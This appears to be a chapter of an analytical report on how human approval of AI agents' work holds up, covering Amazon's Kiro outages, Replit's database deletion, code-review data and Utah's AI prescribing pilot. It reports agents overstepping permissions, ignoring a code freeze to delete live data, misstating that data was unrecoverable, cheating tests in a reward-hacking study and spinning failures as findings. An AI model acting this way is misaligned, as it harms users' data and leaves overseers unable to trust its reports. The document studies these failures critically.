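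Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push a change. But according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, it was running with its operator's permissions, which were broader than anyone expected. That access let it act without the sign-off Amazon required.

Amazon responded in February 2026 with a public correction that blamed user error, a misconfigured role, rather than AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also stressed that the problem affected only one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that the service had gone down for an entire partition, the separately run part of AWS that serves mainland China.

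Both explanations can be right. An engineer with too much access could have deleted the environment by hand, but probably wouldn't have chosen to. Excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them, because it may take drastic steps to finish its task.

Amazon acknowledged a second incident when it told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. It then issued a public correction saying it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. The two statements are consistent if the second incident never reached a service that customers use, as Amazon had already told the newspaper.

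Amazon denied that AI was at fault but confirmed that it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers depend on). This is good evidence that an accident can restore human approval, since the company announced the new rule itself. However, the rule is narrower than a permission prompt, because a colleague must approve someone's access but doesn't necessarily see what an agent then does with it.

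### The March outages

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, and some couldn't see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, examined the outages at a weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for the meeting included a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Other outlets quickly repeated the rule as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* called it a new kind of approval requirement,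 and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* drew a lesson from it about human oversight.

Amazon published another correction that week, and a spokesperson gave further denials to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*. The main claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Basis | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes were a factor in a series of incidents | Briefing note seen by the Financial Times | Only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools |
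| AI-written code caused outages | Early press coverage | No incident involved AI-written code |
| Senior engineers must sign off juniors' AI-assisted changes | The Financial Times' paraphrase of the note | No such requirement exists |
| Changes to critical retail systems would face "controlled friction" | Treadwell's note, as CNBC reported it | Not mentioned in the correction |
| Changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews, during a 90-day reset | Internal documents, as Business Insider reported them | Not mentioned in the correction |

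The first disagreement is partly about dates. Amazon's denial covers the outages the meeting reviewed, all from about one week. The pattern in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025. AI may have played a part in several incidents over those months and in only one that week.

The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and found that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg treats the deletion as a sign that Amazon was hiding the answer. It may have been, but the reference may also have been deleted because it was wrong.

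The sign-off rule is well known, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The Financial Times quoted other parts of the note but only paraphrased this one, so readers can't tell how firm the original wording was. Amazon has specifically denied the rule. Treadwell may have proposed it and then dropped it, or it may have applied only to some teams. Either way, it shouldn't count as a confirmed case of a company restoring human approval.

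### The ninety-day reset

The reported reset is a better candidate. According to NDTV, it covered 335 "Tier-1" systems, those whose failure directly affects shoppers, and required engineers to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. Amazon said it had not introduced new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools", but that does not rule out a requirement for everyone who works on a critical system.

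Requiring extra review based on which system a change affects also makes more sense than requiring it whenever AI helped. Suppose a team has eight junior engineers who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week, and two senior engineers who need 15 minutes to review each change. The reviews would take 20 hours, or a quarter of the senior engineers' combined working week. As agents get faster, the juniors will make more changes, and soon nearly every change at the company will count as AI-assisted. Limiting the extra review to critical systems reduces reviewing time and has people check the changes where a mistake would do the most harm, which is also the aim of Schulman's leash.

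More reviewers might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon connects with AI. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so a person was already in the loop. Amazon concluded that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Automatic limits on how much damage a single change can do might therefore help, as might deleting old wiki pages. Amazon said only that it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

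Staffing may have mattered too. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more incidents needing an urgent response. Amazon, which had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputed this. If the engineers were right, Amazon was requiring more human checks with fewer employees to do them.

### Brandwine's case against constant approval

By June, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, was arguing publicly that human approval is a poor safeguard. He told The Register that people are "a little bit precious about humans" and that humans "are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*).

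Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Brandwine bases his argument on the "normalization of deviance", in which people skip a procedure, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. Brandwine's example is an emergency room where new staff respond to every alarm. After enough false alarms they stop, and eventually a patient is harmed. He predicts that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which seems to support his prediction.

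However, the emergency room is an odd example for Brandwine's conclusion, because too many false alarms are a reason to have fewer and better alarms, not to remove the nurses. His objection is strongest against repeated approvals in what he calls a "tight loop". It doesn't obviously apply to Amazon's peer review of production access, which should happen much less often.

He wants "accountability end to end" instead of constant approval. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted for Eric, not that Eric acted. Agents also get tightly limited permissions and automatic guardrails. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent remains responsible.

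The limited permissions address the weakness that Kiro exposed in December, when the agent had all of its operator's permissions. Holding people responsible gives them a reason to set agents up carefully, but it doesn't stop a bad action already under way. It also means there is always a person to blame, so any accident with an agent can be called "user error".

Brandwine also described agents that fixate on one destructive solution. An agent asked to upgrade a database may keep trying to delete and rebuild it, which is close to what Kiro reportedly did. He found that explaining in the system prompt why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it. This helps, but the model can still ignore an explanation, so explaining is not a substitute for withholding permission.

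Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells the infrastructure on which other companies run agents, and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step. The Next Web's report on the interview lists Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing, but their agreement is loose. The Google executive Hembree quotes was discussing defence against cyberattacks, and IBM wanted people to be accountable at every stage of AI development. IBM complained that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", where the reviewer takes the blame for a system somebody else built.

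### The October memo

In October, Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers and published the accompanying memo. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces the memo, in which Amazon tells engineers that AI will be central to their profession and that they should start using it daily as soon as possible. "We all need to embrace this change," the company warns, "or we risk being left behind."

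The company's engineering leaders chose not to define good practice with AI because any definition would look outdated within a year. They focused instead on results for customers, the business and the team. A guideline written on that principle is unlikely to include a fixed rule about who must approve what.

The memo lists code reviews among the things Amazon has counted to measure its engineers' output. Counting reviews gives engineers a reason to finish them quickly, and the quickest way is to approve the code without checking it. The memo calls all such measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, but says they are appropriate if people use them with care.

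Amazon is pressing its staff to adopt AI. Teams and individuals who aren't adopting AI or raising their output "are falling behind", according to a memo quoted in Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). The memo advises managers to look at the teams near the bottom tenth for AI use and find out why. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. According to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), managers should have done production work with AI tools themselves and be able to describe a task where AI helped and one where it didn't.

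Amazon gives sceptics some protection. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) highlights the line that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing". But engineers who reach that finding are supposed to document it, share it with colleagues, take it to their manager and look for solutions, which is more trouble than using the AI. Some employees had already given agents pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which Amazon shut down.

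This is pressure on employees more than from rival companies, and it existed before the outages. In an earlier TechSpot report, *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, engineers described teams that had halved in size but were still expected to produce as much code. A feature that once took a few weeks might now be due in a few days. Careful review is hard to fit into such a schedule, whatever the official rules are.

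The accidents didn't make Amazon's leaders noticeably more cautious in public. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that an AWS team, Velocity Labs, had taken an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Three weeks later, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold, according to *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026).

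The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik criticized Amazon's haste but told Rogelberg in March that AI adoption couldn't be stopped because "everybody is going to deploy AI". He wanted companies to find a middle ground between becoming obsolete without AI and ruining their business with it.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit's failure came earlier, in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with its agent and describing the experience on X. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, it ran commands on the live database anyway and deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

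The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. The agent also wrote an apology saying it had panicked. News reports emphasized this, but it is poor evidence about the cause of the failure, since a language model can write a plausible confession regardless of what happened.

Lemkin had asked for the kind of human approval that, according to the competitiveness objection, people will abandon. But his rule was only an instruction in a conversation, like the one that the OpenClaw agent lost while deleting Summer Yue's email, and nothing in the software enforced it. Competition hadn't persuaded Lemkin to give up control, which he thought he had.

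Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion "should never be possible". Over that weekend the company began automatically separating each app's development database from its production database. Before this, an agent testing a change could work on the same data that customers were using. With separate databases, a command that empties the development database leaves the live records intact.

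Masad also announced work on staging environments, where a nearly finished version of an app can run before customers see it, and a fix to make the agent consult Replit's documentation. Users could still use the one-click restore as a last resort. To give users a real code freeze, Replit was working on a planning and chat mode in which the agent couldn't change the code.

None of these measures required a person to approve the agent's commands one by one. The planning mode lets users choose when the agent may start building, and users still decide when to publish an app. Between those two steps, Replit now relies on a technical barrier instead of an approval rule that its agent could ignore. In September 2025, two months after the deletion, Replit gave the agent more freedom by launching Agent 3, which it advertised as able to work by itself for up to 200 minutes.

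### Which controls lasted

Amazon restored some human approval and added more automatic limits on its agents, while Replit relied almost entirely on automatic limits. Amazon announced no end date for its peer review for production access, so that requirement may well have lasted beyond the year. Amazon intended the reset to be temporary. If it began in the week of Treadwell's meeting, it ended around June 8, twelve days before Brandwine's interview appeared.

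This probably has a lot to do with how much work and delay each control causes. Two extra reviews slow down every change to 335 systems, and the people waiting for them will ask when the reviews can end. A separate database takes work to build but delays nobody afterwards, so neither Replit nor its customers have much reason to remove it. These cases suggest that accidents make companies more careful, but that human approval is the safeguard they are most likely to drop as time passes.

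For users like Lemkin, that may be a good trade. The separation protects them even when they have approved so many commands that they are too tired to check the next one. But it only works while the agent is using a copy, and most useful work eventually has to be done on the real system. Yue's agent had also behaved well in a test inbox before it was given the real one.

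## Surveys and repository data on code review across companies

Companies that describe their review process in public are usually proud of it. Vercel, Intercom, Anthropic and OpenAI also sell AI products, which gives them more reason than most companies to trust an AI reviewer. Surveys and public repositories cover teams that are more typical. Most survey respondents say they still review AI-written code by hand, but it isn't clear how closely they read it, or how closely people read code before agents arrived.

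### The LeadDev survey

LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs events for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. 38% said review cycles had slowed since AI tools arrived, and 25% said they had sped up.

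Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organizations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% said yes to both, which suggests that many organizations use AI review in addition to human review.

Manual review can be fairly shallow, though. Some 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Just 14% worked somewhere with clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look.

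Most of these organizations would also struggle to notice if weaker review did harm, because only 22% track the defects that reach production and 24% track nothing about code review. Vercel, by contrast, could set a revert rate at which it would end its experiment.

The sample is small enough that the 47% could be off by about five points either way even if respondents were chosen at random, and people who answer a survey about AI code review may not be typical engineers. CodeRabbit also gains from these results, because a review bottleneck is a reason to buy an AI reviewer, and worry about agents checking their own work is a reason to buy one from a company other than the agent's maker. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers there who ship risky changes without asking for a review can no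 longer skip review until their record improves.

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) fits the respondents' complaints about delay. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, examined 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. AI pull requests waited 4.6 times longer than other pull requests for a review to start, but were then reviewed twice as fast. Reviewers seem to put these changes off and then hurry, although the faster reviews could also mean the changes are simpler to read.

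### Approvals without a word

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 public GitHub repositories rather than surveying reviewers. It found that 62% of approvals were silent, meaning that a person other than the author approved the change without writing anything. The count excludes trivial edits, documentation, routine dependency updates and the work of bots, for which silence is often appropriate.

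To test whether AI had increased silent approvals, Reviewsaur compared repositories with their own past. It could find no repositories without AI to use as a comparison, since 87% of the eligible ones contained files for AI tools. Among repositories with at least 30 suitable pull requests in each period, the share of silent approvals rose by 8.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2026. As a check, Reviewsaur also looked at 2019 to 2022, when a general decline in reviewing habits should already have been visible. In the 41 repositories it could follow through all three years, the share fell by 0.8 points in the earlier period and rose by 8.4 in the later one.

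This design is sensible, but Reviewsaur's other figures for the same 41 repositories look different. The share of silent approvals fell 6.6 points, from 56.6% in 2019 to 50% in 2022, then rose 13.8 points to 63.8% in 2026. Both sets of figures could be correct, for example if one shows the median change per repository and the other compares overall levels. But in the second set, the share wasn't flat in the earlier period, and nearly half of the later rise only returned it to its 2019 level.

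As with Vercel's comment-free reviews, a reviewer who approves a change silently may still have read it, and may have discussed it with its author in person or on Slack. Reviewsaur claims only that such approvals leave no evidence of engagement. It also found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the code. These are much better evidence of rubber-stamping, but they are very few for a study of this size.

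*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024; LGTM is short for "looks good to me") found comment-free reviews on 64.7% of the pull requests in its projects. On manual inspection, these reviews showed signs of careless approval 3.5 times as often as reviews with comments. However, developers didn't reopen the associated issues significantly more often. A lack of comments therefore seems to be a reasonable sign of a hasty review but a poor predictor of later problems.

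Reviewsaur sells a tool that summarizes each code change and quizzes people on it before they can approve it, much as Schulman imagined an AI quizzing the person who approves its actions. The company has a commercial interest in persuading customers that reviewers approve changes without reading them. *PRs merged after minimal review*, by Graphite, which also sells review tools, used data from January 2023 onwards and found that reviewers had approved 46% of merged pull requests without a comment.

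The Reviewsaur data also don't fit a simple account in which competition removes oversight. Many public repositories belong to volunteers who face no market competition, yet people approve code without comment there too. Code in company repositories wasn't reviewed more carefully than code elsewhere, although companies didn't skip the approval itself. Workload looks like a more direct cause. Since 2022, code per author had risen by 40%, and the busiest reviewer in a repository was handling 47% more lines. Competition may increase the workload in companies, but data from public repositories can't show whether it does.

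### How often people review agents' work

Academic researchers have mostly studied AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Because many of their studies use the same data, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Only 15.9% had any recorded involvement by a human reviewer. To see whether this was unusual, they also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. As shares of all pull requests in each group, their counts work out as follows:

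| Recorded review | Agents' PRs, all repositories | Agents' PRs, shared repositories | People's PRs, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| **AI only** | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| **People and AI** | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **People only** | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's. In the repositories outside this comparison, only about 10% of agents' pull requests show any sign of a human reviewer. So the low overall rate of human review for agents' pull requests has more to do with which projects agents work in than with reviewers ignoring agents' code.

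About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Such instructions can be useful supervision, but a reviewer who tells an agent to make the tests pass hasn't necessarily evaluated its code.

Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved it. By their count, 69% of people's own pull requests had no human reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, put the figure for merged human-written pull requests at about 14%. The samples differ too, but with a gap that large, the level in any one of these studies is weak evidence by itself, and comparisons within a study are safer.

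Agarwal and colleagues also followed the same repositories over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen almost to 14%, the share for human-written pull requests. This is the best evidence in the repository data against the competitiveness objection, because people who had been merging agents' code unchecked started to check it while agents were becoming faster and more common.

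How much independent review agents' code gets depends on who counts as a reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, reads the result and merges it. The code has been independently reviewed if the agent counts as its author, but not if the developer does. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's. The Claude Code team's goal of at most one human, who may be the author, has the same ambiguity.

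AI-written code can also look like human work in repository data, because agents often open pull requests from a person's account. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, the records couldn't show whether engineers could tell when an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request, or whether they read every changed line, so researchers had to ask them.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

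People may review more agent-written changes while giving each one less attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

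Approval of agents' pull requests may instead have risen because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. But the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, as you would expect if reviewers were changing with experience. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis, also found approval rising for agents' pull requests but no clear trend for human-written ones.

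Of the 400, 28% became less approving and another 20% didn't change, so I would not conclude that reviewers generally gave up. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so Yu and colleagues suspect that growing backlogs made people hurry. LinearB likewise found a long wait followed by a quick review.

Yu's result is compatible with that of Agarwal and colleagues, though they treat the two as opposites. Yu's data end at about the time unreviewed merges started to decline in Agarwal's. The studies also measure different things: Agarwal's measures how many changes were reviewed, and Yu's measures what regular reviewers did during review. People don't always review AI-generated code less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

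### Acceptance and defects

People accept less of agents' work than we might expect if they were approving it by reflex. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) cites evidence that they merge a significantly smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. This could be because agents get harder jobs or work for weaker programmers, but *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a comparison that deals with much of that problem. Pull requests created with Claude Code were less likely to be merged than those the same developers had written themselves for the same projects. Most of the Claude Code pull requests were merged, nearly half of them only after a person had revised them, according to the summary in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026).

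A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding a fault in it. When researchers examined rejected agent pull requests by hand, they found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. An abandoned pull request doesn't harm the product, but it isn't a sign of careful oversight.

The figures on defects come mainly from companies that sell review tools. CodeRabbit's *2025 was the year of AI speed* reports 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), which covers 22,743 AI pull requests, reports 1.6 times as many review findings per pull request. Kodus describes this as AI writing more bugs, but a finding is only something its reviewer flagged, and developers acted on only a third of its suggestions. The number of findings per pull request also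 depends on length. If AI pull requests were 50% longer than human ones, 1.6 times the findings would mean only about 7% more per line.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which code churn (roughly, how much code is soon rewritten or deleted) rose by 861% as teams adopted AI heavily. The rise suggests a lot of wasted work, but not necessarily harm to customers, because an agent can raise churn by repeatedly rewriting its own draft before anyone uses it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that even reverts can reflect a redesign rather than a defect. None of these figures can show how many faults a human reviewer would have caught.

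### Is an AI reviewer independent?

Whether a decline in human review matters depends partly on what replaces it. paddo's worry about Claude checking Claude's code applies wherever the same model writes and reviews the code.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of how well models do its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably have been convinced.

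Models can also be biased towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which more advanced models were no less biased, and some were more biased. But Epoch's tasks included graphic design and research planning, and preferring one piece of work to another differs from missing a bug. These results make shared blind spots in code review more plausible, but they don't measure them.

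*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which the AI reviewer did surprisingly well. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

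In most of the experiments, software accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In one, Vaid replaced this check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents that wrote them. So a model can catch cheating by copies of itself, at least when the cheating plainly breaks a written rule. It is less likely to catch bugs caused by a misunderstanding it shares with the model that wrote the code, like those paddo found when another company's model checked Claude's work.

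Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. After seeing a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents that worked next cheated too. The reviewer would presumably have caught most of those too, but it would have had to keep doing so. Software teams create similar conditions when agents can read each other's rejected pull requests.

A bad shortcut could do more harm once merged, because later agents may treat it as an approved example. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. This is a problem for arrangements like Mirage Security's, where people read AI-approved changes up to a week later. By then, other agents may have imitated a change the reviewer wants to undo.

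Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task contained a test that code couldn't pass without cheating, which should be rare in a well-run codebase.

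When AI both writes and reviews a pull request in an ordinary project, people may still have been involved. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, make this point about their data, which record only the AI reviews. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verified what the AI reviewer flagged. That protects against false alarms but not against problems the AI reviewer misses.

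### How much review was there to lose?

Much of the thin review that people now blame on AI predates it. In Reviewsaur's 41 repositories, 63.8% of approvals in 2026 were silent, meaning the reviewer left no comment. That share has risen by 8.4 to 13.8 percentage points since 2022, depending on which of Reviewsaur's calculations is used. The increase accounts for about 13% to 22% of the silent approvals in 2026, and the rest would probably have been silent anyway. Vercel's reviewers were also approving over half of pull requests without a comment before the company stopped requiring approval.

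The amount of code approved without comment has grown much faster than the share of approvals that are silent. Reviewsaur found that the typical pull request grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026. If the share of silent approvals rose from 54% to 62% over that period, and they cover changes of typical size, then the code approved without comment rose from about 4,600 to 7,700 lines per 100 approvals. Most of this two-thirds increase comes from larger changes. It leaves out growth in the number of pull requests, which half of LeadDev's respondents put at 25% or more per developer.

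In some repositories, only about one in ten agent pull requests shows any human involvement. It is harder to say what was lost there, because much of that code might not exist without agents, in which case no human would have had to review it. The loss is clearer in projects where people and agents work side by side. People take part in reviews of agents' changes there about as often as in reviews of other people's changes. But an agent's change is only a third as likely to be reviewed by people alone, and a larger share of people's comments on it are instructions to a machine.

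## Where rules still require a person's approval

A software company can let AI approve its code largely when it likes, and even SOC 2 auditors have accepted this. But American state and federal rules normally restrict prescribing medicine to licensed professionals, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, so a company can't drop the physician just because its rivals are faster. Medicine is therefore a good place to look at whether law can preserve human approval where markets might not.

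In October 2026, Utah let one company begin removing the physician from prescribing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that an AI from Nolla Health could write initial acne prescriptions, starting at $4.99 a month, with three stages of physician review. In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI only renews prescriptions that a physician has already written.

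### Nolla's three stages

A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The AI then picks from a short list of low-risk creams and gels, and it can't prescribe pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a fixed rule called a hard stop makes the software block the case or pass it to a person if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

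ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's version of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| **Two** | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
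| **Three** | All later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

Two other accounts of the Utah pilot differ from the table. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage two and weekly sampling in stage three. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes stage two as covering the *next* 500 or so patients. The state's description matches the table on how often physicians conduct reviews.

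The pilot began on October 5 and lasts a year. If the first two stages run for their minimum lengths, stage three could start on December 28 and last more than nine months.

### How fast advance approval disappears

If each patient gets one prescription, the share that physicians approved in advance is 100 divided by the number of patients so far:

| Patients so far | Approved in advance | Reviewed at some point |
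|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 20% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

(The last column assumes that stage two ends at the 500th patient, and leaves out the extra reviews of escalations and side effects.)

The cumulative share makes the change look more gradual than it is. By the 101st patient, physicians no longer approve prescriptions in advance.

Every prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record. In stage three, that physician will be answerable for all the prescriptions, though nobody will have checked nine in ten of them. Brandwine wanted similar accountability at Amazon, and IBM's complaint about "liability laundering" applies here too.

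Nolla has a commercial reason to want the later stages. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, two reviews cost $15, or about three months of subscription at the introductory price. A business could afford that for 100 patients, but probably not for 50,000.

### A plan is not the same as erosion

On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, people fell behind on reviews before they came to trust the agents. Utah's plan requires Nolla to show it can be trusted before physicians cut back their reviews. To move on, Nolla has to reach 95% agreement with physicians, with no serious adverse events and no missed hard stops, and then get the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

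Vercel also set limits before it stopped requiring human review, but it could have ignored them without breaking a promise to any outsider, whereas Nolla is bound by an agreement with Utah. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all parties, including the state's licensing division, must sign any change to the plan. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. But the clause on amendments lets the company and the officials loosen the plan together without a vote in the legislature.

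Nolla's targets look fairly easy. The company reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, so the AI could pass even if it did slightly worse than before. The Utah Department of Commerce set higher targets for Legion Health, whose AI only renews existing prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98% agreement over 250 requests, then more than 99% over the next 1,000. The difference may be justified, since competent physicians can prefer different acne creams and a second-best cream does little harm.

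One hundred patients is also a small sample. If the true rate of agreement were 92%, Nolla would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Having no serious events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.7%, by the method Vercel used for its reverts. The state's guidance refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance, which would be a better test, but it is hard to see how the first 100 patients would supply that many.

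A bigger problem is that agreement depends on how carefully the physicians check, as well as on how good the AI is. A physician who approves the AI's recommendation without thinking still counts as agreeing with it. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Having two physicians helps only if at least one of them is paying attention. The team overseeing the pilot also includes Nolla's own chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul.

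Physicians could deal with much of this by choosing a treatment before they see the AI's choice. The state could also slip occasional wrong prescriptions into the queue, as Anthropic did with its commands, and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Signs that the results matter

The most convincing sign that the targets matter would be a pilot that missed one and stayed at the same stage or went back one. If every pilot advances as soon as the minimum number of weeks has passed, the targets may be a formality, although a good AI would produce the same record. Publishing the disagreements as well as the rate of agreement would help people tell which is the case. Utah's office receives monthly reports and is legally required to audit participants, and outside auditors are also supposed to check the decision logs.

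The older pilot offers some evidence that the state doesn't advance pilots on a fixed schedule. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, went live in January 2026, and physicians were still approving every renewal in late April. The state has also made the plan stricter. Originally, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own, and two drugs have been removed from the list. It isn't clear whether data or criticism prompted these changes.

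In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. They also argued that financial motives had overridden patient safety.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials denied any financial interest, pointed out that the board's role was advisory, and argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. Physician review is a slightly awkward reason to continue a pilot designed to work without human approval.

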